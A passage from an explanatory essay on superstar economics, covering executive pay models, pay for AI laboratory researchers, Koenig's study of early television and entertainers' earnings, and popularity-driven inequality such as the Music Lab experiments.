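From 1946 to 1975, a 1% rise in the average company's value was associated with a rise of about 0.14% in executive pay. From 1976 to 2005 the figure was 0.94%, close to the one-for-one relationship the model requires. The link between a company's own size and what it paid its executives changed much less. Hidden benefits are unlikely to explain the years when pay was flat. Frydman and Saks calculate that for pay to have grown as fast from 1950 to 1970 as it did from 1980 to 2000, pensions and perks would have had to reach $2.4 million per executive by 1970, almost three times the pay recorded in company filings.

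Frydman and Saks doubt the later relationship too. Two quantities that both rise for thirty years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. When they compared yearly changes in pay with yearly changes in average company value, the estimate fell from 0.94% to 0.21%.

Gabaix and Landier, who had seen an earlier version of these results, accept that their model does not fit the period before 1970 without changes. They suggest that companies may have trained their own chief executives, as Japanese companies still did, rather than recruiting them from other companies. Other possibilities are that more people acquired the skills for the job, that unions and social norms held pay down, or that managers made less difference when the work was more routine. Frydman and Saks object to one explanation of this kind, that general management skills became more valuable than knowledge of a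 particular company. They argue that skills change too slowly to explain the sharp change in the trend in pay.

The financial crisis provided a better test of the worry about shared trends, because company values fell as well as rose. Gabaix and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2009 the average value of the 500 largest companies fell by 17% and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the direction the model predicts both times, but its fall was larger than predicted if company size includes debt, and smaller if size counts only shares, which lost 38%.

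Two episodes are not enough to make the model fit the 1950s and 1960s. The record as a whole suggests that large companies pay more when they compete for one another's managers or when managers can credibly threaten to leave, not simply because they are large. Even now, few chief executives move from one large company to another, so much of the case for the model depends on the threat of leaving, which is hard to observe.

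### Luck and power over boards

In 2001 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan examined whether chief executives earn more when their companies benefit from events outside their control, such as a change in oil prices. They found that pay responded as much to a dollar gained through luck as to a dollar gained in general. Better-governed companies paid less for luck, which suggested that managers at other companies were taking money that a stronger board would have refused them.

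The assignment model can explain part of this finding. When expensive oil makes every oil company more valuable, each has more to gain from a good manager and will bid more for one. Pay then rises across the industry even though no manager has done anything to deserve it. But a well-governed company faces the same rival bids as a badly governed one, so the model does not explain why governance should matter. Gabaix and Landier looked for a related pattern in their own data and found no significant evidence that badly governed companies raised pay more after their share prices rose. They acknowledge that their governance index is noisy, which makes such a pattern harder to find.

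The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried developed the broadest version of the criticism in their 2004 book *Pay without Performance* and in earlier work. They argue that chief executives have power over the boards that are supposed to bargain with them. Outrage among shareholders and the public limits executives' pay, in this view, so executives favour forms of pay that hide how much they receive. Stock options, for instance, look like an incentive to perform well, and they did not appear as a cost in company accounts until the mid-2000s.

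Gabaix and Landier reply that if managerial power explained the entire increase in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would be stealing about 80% of her pay. That is a good argument against managerial power as the only cause, but it could still be a large one. They also find that pay is only 11% higher at firms whose governance is two standard deviations worse on their index. Because the index is noisy, this figure is an underestimate.

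Gabaix and Landier's best argument is that simple skimming cannot explain how pay varies with company size. A manager who skimmed a fixed fraction of her company's cash flow would earn twice as much at a company twice as large. She actually earns only about a quarter more, yet pay roughly doubles when all companies double in size. A more elaborate skimming model might explain both results if shareholders' outrage depended on what comparable managers earned, but Gabaix and Landier knew of no such model.

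The historical record also fits poorly with Bebchuk and Fried's account. Frydman and Saks note that hostile takeovers were rare and boards were less independent between the 1950s and the 1970s, so managers should have been able to take more, but they took less. Large outside shareholders, who tend to restrain pay, did reduce their average holdings from 12% of a company in the 1930s to 7% in the 1990s, but Frydman and Saks's estimates imply that this raised pay by only about 5%.

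Another explanation for higher pay at larger companies is that they are harder to monitor and so need to give their managers stronger incentives. Autor explains that this theory implies pay should depend more on performance at larger companies, but his slides show the opposite. However, Frydman and Saks show that the result depends on the measure used. In larger companies, executives' wealth changes less for every $1,000 change in company value but more for every 1% change.

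Competition and weak boards can also reinforce each other. In Gabaix and Landier's calibrated model, if 10% of companies decide, for whatever reason, to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay doubles throughout the market. Those companies try to hire better managers than they could otherwise get, and the rest must raise pay or lose their own. If 10% of companies want to pay half as much, pay falls by 9%. A few captured boards could therefore raise pay even at companies whose own boards bargain hard. Comparing well-governed companies with badly governed ones would miss most of this effect, because both would be paying more.

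### Researchers at AI laboratories

A few AI laboratories with very large budgets now bid for a small number of researchers. Evidence about these researchers' pay is much weaker than evidence about the pay of chief executives, which American public companies must disclose. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers only ballpark estimates. It puts ordinary researchers at leading laboratories at around $1 million a year, based on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data from employees. Its figure for the stars, more than $30 million a year, comes from news reports. The best-known figure in this market, the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to researchers at OpenAI, also comes from news reports. A package can cover several years, so it is not directly comparable with annual pay.

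Epoch AI argues that stars can earn this much without being vastly better than their colleagues. ChatGPT serves almost a billion users with a handful of models, so one improvement to a model can reach all of them at once. Rosen calls this joint consumption. It is less obvious why a laboratory could not hire thirty very good researchers for what it pays one star.

Scarce computing power explains why a laboratory cannot replace a star with several very good researchers. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher does not raise the number to four, because the laboratory can still run only ten experiments and the newcomer arrives at the same two insights. In Perri's model of legal work, by contrast, enough ordinary lawyers can match a star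 because each has a separate chance of finding the winning argument.

Talented researchers are also worth more to a laboratory with more computing power, just as talented chief executives are worth more to a larger company. Suppose a researcher's choices make a laboratory's experiments 1% more productive. She is worth about $30 million to a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on computing for research, and about $3 million to one that spends $300 million. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to several executives per company, with the most talented in the jobs where talent matters most. A laboratory has the same reason to put the researcher with the best judgement in charge of its most expensive experiments.

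However, more computing power does not always favour the stars. It makes each decision more consequential, but it also lets a laboratory test more ideas, so predicting which ones will work becomes less important. The example of ten experiments also depends on ordinary researchers all having the same ideas. If their ideas differed, a laboratory with spare computing power could test more of them and rely less on judgement.

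A market with so few employers also doesn't fit the assignment model neatly. The formula for chief executives' pay assumes many companies of nearly every size, which leaves nothing to bargain over. When only a handful of laboratories can make full use of a star, she may be worth far more to her employer than the next bidder would offer, and her pay then depends on how well she bargains. One aggressive new bidder can also change pay throughout the market. Meta's reported offers, for example, could have raised the pay of many researchers who stayed at OpenAI.

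### Other reasons to pay a researcher so much

Employers may pay top researchers partly for information. According to Epoch AI, these researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival laboratories have not run. If this is the main reason for high pay, offers should be highest for people who have just left a leading laboratory, and should fall as their knowledge goes out of date, faster than they would if employers were paying mainly for good judgement.

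Many of the stars also run teams. Epoch AI uses the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as its example of someone whom two lesser researchers could not replace, but adds that he recently described himself as a manager. Part of such a person's pay resembles a chief executive's and would grow with the number of people or AI agents they manage.

The race between laboratories strengthens the superstar effect by making small differences in ability more valuable. Suppose that being first is worth $1 trillion to a laboratory. A researcher who improves its chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is then worth $100 million to it. Much of that gain could come at the expense of the laboratories that lose. Epoch AI compares the situation to high-frequency trading, in which firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. A laboratory may therefore pay a researcher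 far more than her work is worth to society.

Laboratories may also overestimate how much the best researchers matter. Outsiders have no good way to check, because nobody has a satisfactory measure of researcher quality. Epoch AI mentions RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR, but its tasks are small and isolated, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and extensive coordination. The superstar explanation is plausible, especially where computing power is scarce, but no one has yet measured how much of the pay gap it explains.

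Job changes give some indirect evidence. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow workers who left AI-related jobs for other firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most of these workers took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. This rise would be expected if the value of AI talent increasingly depended on the size of the employer. But among workers leaving other kinds of jobs, the top tenth of firms took about 83% throughout the period, so AI may only have been catching up with the rest of the labour market.

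Past hiring also helped firms to hire more. In the United States, a firm that had hired twice as many AI workers as another went on to attract slightly more than twice as many new ones, compared with slightly less than twice as many for other workers. But the leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how central they were in the network of job moves, and about 27% of the American firms in the top tenth for AI dropped out of it each year, compared with about 10% for other jobs. Employers that were behind could evidently still become important destinations for AI workers.

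The study also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's centrality in the network went with a market valuation about 2.3% higher the following year, even after allowing for how many AI workers the firm employed. Li and colleagues suggest that central firms gain earlier access to experienced workers and their know-how. This gives some support to the idea that employers pay for what researchers have learned elsewhere, though the correlation may also arise because firms with good prospects attract people more easily. The study covers AI jobs of all kinds, at employers including Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and its data end before Meta's reported offers to OpenAI's researchers.

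## What television did to entertainers' pay

Chief executives' pay rose while companies grew, share prices soared and boards changed, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. The effect of early American television on entertainers' pay is easier to isolate, because a government timetable determined which cities got stations first. In the late 1940s, performers in those cities suddenly gained a mass audience, while performers elsewhere still played to a single hall. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used that timetable for what remains the main causal test of Rosen's theory.

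Television was a scale-related technical change, one that makes it cheaper or easier for one producer to serve a large market. In the working-paper version of the study, Koenig (2019) estimated that live shows had reached an average of 1,165 people, while the median television station could reach about 75,000 households.

### Why early television made local stars

At first, most stations had to produce their shows live and near their antennas because the country lacked the infrastructure to relay programmes between stations. Stations could ship shows elsewhere on film, but the picture quality was poor. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, also required each one to keep its main studio in the principal community it served.

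A new station gave performers in its area a larger audience. Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, wore a jewelled turban and played exotic music, became a local favourite on the Los Angeles station KTLA. A local television magazine's poll named him the personality "most deserving of national recognition".

Local filming declined rapidly after Ampex introduced its videotape recorder in 1956. Stations immediately ordered more than 70 machines, and all the networks had begun using them by the next year. A recorded show from elsewhere was now a close substitute for a live local one, so production moved to Los Angeles and New York.

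### Four predictions

Koenig begins with the assignment model, with theatres in place of companies. A theatre's revenue is proportional to (size × talent)^(1/φ), where a lower φ means that large audiences are easier to serve. Suppose that the theatre at the top fraction p of the ranking has size p^(−h) and its performer has talent p^(−k). Revenue, and with it pay, is then proportional to p^(−(h+k)/φ). This is a Pareto curve with exponent

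a = φ/(h + k).

Television lowers φ, which lowers the exponent and makes pay more concentrated. It also lets the best performers serve more of the market, which lowers the price of entertainment and therefore everyone's pay. Suppose the exponent falls from 3 to 2 and the lowest pay falls from $1,000 to $500.

| Income level | Performers above it before | Performers above it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
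| $20,000 | 0.0125% | 0.0625% | five times as many |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 times as many |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% | none |
| $2,000 | 12.5% | 6.25% | half as many |

The example illustrates the first three of Koenig's predictions: more performers have very high incomes, the proportional increase is larger at higher incomes, and middle-paid jobs become less common, with the share of performers earning between $2,000 and $4,000 falling from 11% to 5%. The fourth prediction is that total employment falls, because some performers can now earn more in another occupation.

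Unlike the superstar model, the simple model of skill-biased technical change opens no gap between the best and the nearly best. It also makes falling pay and employment hard to explain, because better technology raises demand for labour in that model. With enough separate skill groups the model could fit any pattern, but Koenig objects that it could then never be proved wrong. It would also have to assume that the technology helps the most productive workers most, which is the result that needs explaining. In the superstar model, the same change in φ applies to everyone and produces unequal gains.

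### How the study compares places

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets, each made up of places linked by commuting, and followed them through the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970. Each census asked about wages in the previous year, so the 1940 figures are for 1939, before television, and the 1950 figures are for 1949, when stations were filming in about 5% of the markets. The study covers actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

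The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that got a station with the change in places that did not. If the share of high earners rose from 4% to 9% in places with a station and from 4% to 5% in places without one, the estimated effect of the station would be 4 percentage points. The estimate is reliable only if entertainers' pay would have changed by similar amounts in both groups without the stations. The timetable makes that more plausible, because the FCC ranked places by characteristics such as population, not by how well their entertainers were doing.

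Koenig's main measure is the share of local entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1% of all American earners. The threshold was about $8,000 a year in the 1950 census, so many of these "superstars" were well-paid local performers rather than national celebrities. He divided the number of high earners by a fixed number of entertainers so that the share would not rise simply because badly paid performers left the occupation.

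### Gains at the top and losses in the middle

One local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers whose pay was in the national top 1%, raising it by about 4 percentage points from a base of about 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.6 points. The doubling is the smallest proportional increase Koenig reports for his main specification. The number of high-earning entertainers per head of local population rose by 133%, and their total number rose by 199%.

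The number of entertainers earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American wages rose by about 50%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the 2019 version, the effect on this group was a tenth as large as at the very top. Both versions support the prediction that gains grow toward the top, but it is uncertain how much smaller the gains are just below it. The increase was smaller still between the 90th and 95th percentiles. The number of entertainers fell between the 25th and 90th percentiles and grew in the lowest quarter of the wage distribution.

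Koenig also estimated that a station raised the share of local entertainment income going to the top 10% of entertainers by about 26%, the share of the top 1% by 57% and the share of the top 0.1% by 97%. The larger increases nearer the top follow from his method, so they do not independently confirm that gains grow toward the top. He calculated the shares by fitting a Pareto curve to each market, and on such a curve the top fraction p receives p^(1 − 1/a) of income, where a is the curve's exponent. Any fall in a must then raise the logarithm of the top 0.1% share by three times as much as that of the top 10% share, and the estimates have almost exactly this ratio. They are still evidence that pay became more concentrated, by about as much as if a had fallen from 3 to 2.3.

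To measure the effect on employment, Koenig compared places that could receive a television signal with places that could not, because a show filmed in one city could take customers from performers in the next. A signal reduced the number of entertainers by about 13%. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from about 1% to more than 20%, but it stays between 11% and 13% when he allows for demographic changes or separate trends in each market.

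Spending at county fairs suggests that customers switched from live shows to television. Using records from more than 4,000 fairs between 1946 and 1957, Koenig found that spending on grandstand shows, the part of a fair most like television, fell significantly when a signal arrived. Spending on sweets and fairground rides held up.

### Audience size and competition between stations

In the same experiment, doubling the audience that local stars could reach raised pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers by about 12%. A simple comparison of cities in 1939 suggests a larger effect, but nearly all of it disappears once Koenig allows for other differences between the cities. Research on chief executives' pay could be misleading for the same reason, because it relies mostly on correlations between pay and company size.

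In a later draft, Koenig (2021) estimated that the stars received only about a fifth of the extra revenue from larger audiences. How much they received depended on whether stations had to compete for them, because a performer needs a rival offer to turn the value of a larger audience into pay. Where there was only one station, the share of entertainers in the national top 1% hardly changed. Where there were several, it rose by about 9 percentage points more, although this estimate is imprecise. The places with several stations were probably larger cities, but competition is a more likely explanation than city size, because top pay also stayed flat where a licensing freeze had kept a second station from opening.

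### Could something else explain the results?

The licensing freeze offers a way to check whether entertainers' pay would have boomed anyway in the cities that got television first. In 1948 the FCC discovered that an error in its model of how signals travel had let neighbouring stations interfere with one another. It stopped issuing licences while it reviewed the model, and resumed in 1952. Koenig used FCC records to identify the places that had been next in line for a station. The share of entertainers among top earners there did not change before, during or after the planned launches. Because the FCC gave priority to larger places, the blocked ones were probably smaller than those that already had stations, so this check could miss a boom confined to the biggest cities.

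A general boom in those cities should also have raised the pay of other well-paid workers. Koenig looked at doctors, engineers, managers and service professionals in the same places and found no effect for the group. The estimate for managers alone is 3.6 points, not far below the 4.9 points for entertainers in the same comparison, but it is not statistically significant. When Koenig compared entertainers with these other occupations in the same place and year, a station still raised the share of entertainers in the top 1% by about 4 points.

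Stars might also have moved to cities with stations, which would raise top pay there without raising anyone's pay. The census asked whether people had moved recently, and entertainers in cities with stations were no more likely to have done so. Even at the upper limit of the estimate, migration would explain only a quarter of the effect. The result barely changes when Koenig leaves out places next to cities with stations.

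The end of local filming offers another test of whether television caused the gains. If it did, they should have disappeared once videotape moved production elsewhere, whereas gains due to a lasting difference between the cities should have remained. After Koenig allowed for the new national filming centres, the gap between places with early stations and the rest had returned to its pre-television level by 1969. Pandit's career followed this pattern. He did not become nationally famous, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at venues that included mall openings. In a coarser comparison of whole states, however, the gap is clearly positive again in 1970, perhaps because the national filming centres are harder to separate from their surroundings at that level.

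Television did not replace one set of stars with an entirely new one, as it might have if it had rewarded a different kind of talent instead of giving existing talent a larger market. Koenig took a 1949 list of about 100 leading television performers and found 59 of them in the 1940 census. After adjustment for age, education and sex, about 60% of the 59 had already been in the top tenth of earners, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. The top tenth is a broad group, though, so performers could have changed places within it.

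Sound film seems to have been more disruptive. In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, Hanssen (2020) found that the arrival of sound in the late 1920s was associated with substantially more careers ending, among both major stars and minor actors. A technology that enlarges the market can still hurt established stars if it changes which skills audiences value.

### How far the results apply

Most of the evidence on local stars' pay comes from the 1950 census, the only one to record wages during the years of local filming. Only the 1940 census recorded wages before television. To look further back, Koenig added state-level tax data on actors and athletes from 1916. These data show no significant difference in earlier trends, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

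The census files also do not record exact wages above a cap. The cap was higher than the threshold for the national top 1%, so it does not affect the count of entertainers who reached that group, but the data do not show how far above the threshold they rose. In a smaller sample of 112 markets, a television station raised pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers by about 20% if the cap is ignored, and by up to about 30% if wages above it are estimated. The study therefore shows that television created more high earners, but it provides little evidence about the pay of the few most famous.

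In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig warns that superstar effects do not arise in occupations where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. For this reason, the 2019 version describes the estimates for entertainers as a likely upper bound for the whole economy.

Other technologies may not always reduce employment as television did, even within entertainment. In *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*, Mauri studied how radio affected the number of American musicians during the 1920s. People might have bought radios for reasons related to local music, so Mauri used differences in soil and terrain, which affected how far a signal could travel, to isolate radio's effect. Radio reduced musicians' share of the population where more than 80% of people lived in urban areas, but increased it where 30% to 40% did. Mauri attributes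 this to radio replacing live music in cities that already had plenty, while giving people elsewhere a taste for it. The study measures employment, not earnings, so it cannot show whether radio also made the best musicians richer.

Some musicians had no such new demand to help them. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites a government estimate that sound film displaced 9,885 cinema musicians within two years, about half of the total. That figure counts lost jobs but doesn't isolate the effect of sound film, and part of the period may overlap with the start of the Depression.

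Outside entertainment, UCLA Anderson Review's *New Technology Lifted Pay, Especially for the Bosses* describes a 2018 working paper by Christopher Poliquin on Brazilian manufacturers that adopted broadband between 2000 and 2010. Average pay rose by about 2.3% after inflation. Directors' pay rose by more than 17%, managers' pay by less than half as much, and supervisors' and ordinary workers' pay by less than 3%. The gains were larger toward the top, as they were with television, but employment rose too. This pattern fits skill-biased technical change at least as well as the superstar effect. The evidence is weaker than Koenig's because the firms chose when to adopt broadband and may have done so when they were about to grow anyway.

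## How network effects and popularity favour a few people

Popularity can raise a performer's pay even if she is no more talented than her rivals, because people often enjoy a performer more when others follow her too, or take her following as a sign that she is good. Most of the early television stars whom Koenig traced were already well paid before television arrived, perhaps only because they were better known than their rivals, rather than more talented.

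### Four effects that share a name

Writers use "network effect" for several mechanisms, which enrich different people. In the textbook case, the telephone, each new subscriber gives every existing subscriber one more person to call. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed such direct benefits in 1985, in a model where people will pay more to join a network if they expect many others to join. These expectations can be self-fulfilling, since a network that everyone expects to fail attracts nobody. Most of the gain goes to the network's owner. An engineer who helped to build the network shares in the gain only if she owns part of the company or can threaten to leave for a rival.

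In an online marketplace, buyers benefit from having more sellers to choose from, and sellers benefit from having more buyers. A typical seller keeps little of this gain, because extra buyers also attract competing sellers and the marketplace can charge for access. A seller does better if her customers would follow her elsewhere. For example, a podcaster who would take a million listeners to a rival app can demand much of what those listeners are worth, whereas an app can easily replace a podcaster whom nobody would follow.

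A singer's fans also benefit from having other fans to talk to about her. This makes the singer herself more valuable, and she can take her fame from one record label to the next, so she is well placed to collect the gain unless a long contract commits her to sharing it.

People also learn from what others choose. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that major record labels release about 6,500 albums in a single year, far more than anyone can try, so listeners use popularity as a guide to quality. This differs from a network effect because having more buyers does not make an album better. Artists at the top of the charts benefit, though a platform that publishes the charts may also attract users by making choices easier.

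Salganik and Watts point out that learning and sharing are hard to tell apart in practice because both lead people to imitate others. The difference affects how secure a star is. Listeners who follow her only because they think she is the best may leave when they discover someone better, while those who follow her because their friends do may stay anyway.

### How equally talented performers become unequal

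Adler's theory, which he first published in 1985, relies on the pleasure people get from following the same star as others. People enjoy art more when they know more about it, and economists call this knowledge "consumption capital". A listener builds it up by hearing an artist, talking about her with friends and reading about her. Friends and newspapers are more likely to discuss a popular artist, so a listener choosing between two equally good singers prefers the better-known one.

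Suppose listeners begin by choosing at random among several equally talented singers. One will happen to get a few more listeners than the others. That makes her slightly more rewarding to follow, so some of the others' listeners switch to her, which makes her more rewarding still.

The initial lead can come from deliberate promotion rather than luck. Adler mentions writers who buy copies of their own books to get onto bestseller lists and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records. But publicity often fails. According to Salganik and Watts, MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months.

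Adler also retells a story about Albert Einstein's arrival in New York in 1921. Thousands of people came to the port to greet the Zionist delegation Einstein was travelling with, but newspapers reported that the crowd had come for him and for relativity. He became the symbol of genius, while physicists who had made equally great contributions did not. The story exaggerates the role of chance, because astronomers' observations of the 1919 eclipse had already made Einstein famous.

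Popularity also solves a problem in Rosen's model, where a star with an equally talented rival earns nothing because the rival can undercut her. Suppose each listener would pay $10 for either singer's music and another $5 to be able to discuss the popular singer with friends. Even if the rival gives her recordings away, the star can charge just under $5 and earn almost $5 million from a million listeners. Adler writes that an equally talented rival cannot win the audience even with a lower price, but this holds only while the price difference is smaller than the value listeners place on discussing the star with friends. If the star charged $8, listeners would be better off with the free recordings.

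Borghans and Groot objected that performers would compete this income away by spending on promotion. Adler replied that when many people could become the star, each has a small chance and so spends little. With 100 equally talented singers and a prize of $5 million, each would spend at most $50,000, and the winner would keep $4.95 million. The star does end up rich, but together the 100 singers could spend $5 million, the entire value of the prize, so the objection still applies to singers as a group.

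Adler's theory also implies that audiences are poor judges of whether a star deserves her position. Listeners could compare two singers fairly only if they knew both equally well. In practice, they compare a star they have heard a hundred times with a newcomer they have heard once, and conclude that the newcomer is not as good.

### When a market tips

A small model shows how strong the pull of popularity must be before one of two equals takes over. Let s be the share of listeners who follow performer A, so that 1 − s follow performer B. Popularity draws a listener towards A with a force of k(2s − 1), which is zero when the two are equally popular. The parameter k measures how much listeners care about popularity compared with their individual tastes. If tastes vary in the way that economists usually assume in models of choice, the market settles where

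s = 1/(1 + exp(−k(2s − 1))).

An equal split always satisfies this equation, but the market may not return to it after a small disturbance. Suppose A's share rises one percentage point above half. Once listeners respond, it will be about k/2 points above half. If k is 2 or less, the lead shrinks each time listeners respond and the market returns to an equal split, though more slowly when k is exactly 2. If k is above 2, the lead grows.

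| Strength of popularity, k | Where the market settles after a small accident |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% to 50% |
| 2 | 50% to 50% |
| 2.2 | 75% to 25% |
| 2.5 | 86% to 14% |
| 3 | 93% to 7% |
| 4 | 98% to 2% |

At k = 3, a performer who starts with 51% of listeners has 57% after five rounds of responses, 85% after ten, and about 93% in the end. If she and her equally good rival charge the same price, she earns 13 times as much. The other 7% of listeners like the rival so much that her popularity does not sway them. Inequality appears abruptly as k rises. Increasing it from 2 to 2.2 turns an equal market into one where the leader has three times as many listeners as her rival.

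### From early luck to a Pareto tail

In markets with many performers and a steady supply of newcomers, popularity can produce the Pareto curve that describes top incomes. This happens through cumulative advantage, in which past success raises the chance of further success, regardless of differences in quality. Herbert Simon modelled this with simple mathematics in 1955. In a music version of his model, listeners buy one record at a time. Each sale has probability α of going to a performer who has never sold anything. Otherwise it goes to an established performer, and someone with 200 past sales is twice as likely to get it as someone with 100.

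After t sales in total, a performer who has made x of them can expect to gain (1 − α)x/t from the next one. On average, then, someone who made her first sale at time t₀ has

x = (t/t₀)^(1−α)

sales by time t. To have more than x sales, she must have started before t × x^(−1/(1−α)). Newcomers arrive at a steady rate, so the fraction of performers who started that early is

share with more than x sales = x^(−1/(1−α)).

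This is a Pareto curve with exponent 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of sales that goes to newcomers. If newcomers get half of all sales, the exponent is 2, and if they get a tenth, it is about 1.1. Sales are therefore more concentrated when newcomers get a smaller share.

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert used the same idea to explain why a few web pages have a huge number of links. In their model, each new page links to existing pages with a probability proportional to the links those pages already have. Every link adds one connection to an old page and one to the new page, so new pages receive half of all connections. This corresponds to α = 0.5 in Simon's model and gives the same exponent of 2.

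Neither model includes differences in talent. The algebra describes average growth, so the oldest performers are always the most popular, but in any single history luck also matters. Suppose two performers start with one fan each, and the probability that a new fan chooses either one is proportional to that performer's existing number of fans. In the long run, every division of the audience is equally likely, from an even split to almost complete dominance by either performer.

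Schulze describes how Kee Chung and Raymond Cox looked for this process in data on American gold records from 1958 to 1989. Among performers with at least one gold record, the share with exactly i was close to 1/(i(i + 1)), so about half had one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three. Simon's model gives this distribution when newcomers are very rare, and Chung and Cox concluded that stardom was a matter of luck. Schulze objects that differences in quality could produce the same pattern if listeners liked variety and their tastes differed somewhat. Assignment models can also produce Pareto tails from differences in talent and market size. The shape of the distribution therefore cannot show whether luck or talent produced it. A better test is to run the same market several times and see whether the same people win.

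### The Music Lab experiments

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran two experiments on a website called Music Lab. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands, which visitors could play, rate from one to five stars and download. Between October 2004 and March 2005, the experiments attracted 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers.

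In each experiment, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. This independent group's downloads served as the measure of each song's quality. The other participants were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so lasting differences between them had to come from chance and from participants' influence on one another.

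The bands were obscure. Salganik and colleagues removed any that toured widely or had popular web pages, and neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised the rest. In a survey, about 14% of participants claimed to have heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented. The share was lower for two of the three real bands in the survey.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them in one column, with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts measure inequality in downloads with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them.

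| | Songs in random order | Songs ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance that a participant played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a participant played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, whose Gini coefficient was only 0.19 in the second experiment. Some of the extra inequality in that experiment probably came from the songs' positions on the screen, because people tend to start at the top of a list. The independent group saw its list in random order, so the comparison does not separate the effect of position from that of popularity. Real charts and search results also combine the two.

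Social information also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. This difference was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was similar, although the favourite songs changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had been in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Success also seemed more predictable. Participants played about twice as many songs as those in the earlier worlds, so they were less likely to overlook a good one.

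### What false rankings did

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested whether songs become popular because they appear popular. Partway through the study, the download chart was inverted, so that the most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second swapped with the second from the bottom, and so on. Across the whole study, which had 12,207 participants, false popularity became real for most songs, as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

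The best songs recovered, however. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the two worlds where the inversion took place. The inversion had moved the first-placed song to the very bottom of a long list. Among the later half of participants, that song still got 99 downloads in one world, compared with 58 for the song that had taken its place, and 75 compared with 74 in the other.

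The songs in Music Lab were fixed, but real musicians can respond to the charts. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 participants to choose a small black-and-white image from a set of up to 12, change up to 24 of its 256 pixels and add the result to the set. Each aimed to make an image that later participants would choose. In half of the 128 separate markets, participants could see how often others had chosen each image.

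Showing how popular each image was raised the Gini coefficient of success from 0.61 to 0.69. This increase is much smaller than in Music Lab, but participants chose each image only about once on average, so even random choices would have given a coefficient of roughly 0.5. When creators could see what was popular, they were less likely to turn an image into something new and more likely to extend a pattern it already contained. For most of the experiment, independent judges rated the resulting images as less attractive and less creative. If musicians behave the same way, popularity affects what rivals produce as well as how many people listen to them.

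### Talent and popularity in real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to measure talent directly or find something that changes popularity alone. Hamlen's study of singers found that record sales rose less than proportionally with vocal quality, and that a singer's sex and race, film appearances and backing band also affected success. Schulze takes these other effects as a sign that success depends on more than talent. They are weak evidence for Adler's theory, because a good band makes better records and a film role may result from fame.

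Football offers better measures of performance. In a 2012 study of the German league, the economists Egon Franck and Stephan Nüesch found that talent and popularity both raised players' market values. They measured popularity as press coverage beyond what a player's performance would explain. The finding supports both Rosen and Adler, though not conclusively. The market values were estimates, and press coverage may have influenced the people who made them. Journalists may also notice abilities that the statistics miss, so some of the apparent effect of popularity may be an effect of talent.

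Talent and fame are hard to separate even in principle, because what buyers pay for may include fame. In Perri's model, buyers' preferences determine quality, and he remarks that a band that sang and played as well as the Rolling Stones would still not have the same quality. Sales data can measure quality in this sense without showing how much of it comes from the music.

Experiments in real markets avoid this problem by giving popularity to people at random. In one, van de Rijt and his colleagues made zero, one or four donations to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects given four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. They were no more likely to reach their funding goals. In Simon's model, a project with four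 donations should attract four times as many new ones as a project with one. If advantages usually grow this slowly, cumulative advantage alone would not produce a Pareto tail.

### Does popularity simply follow quality?

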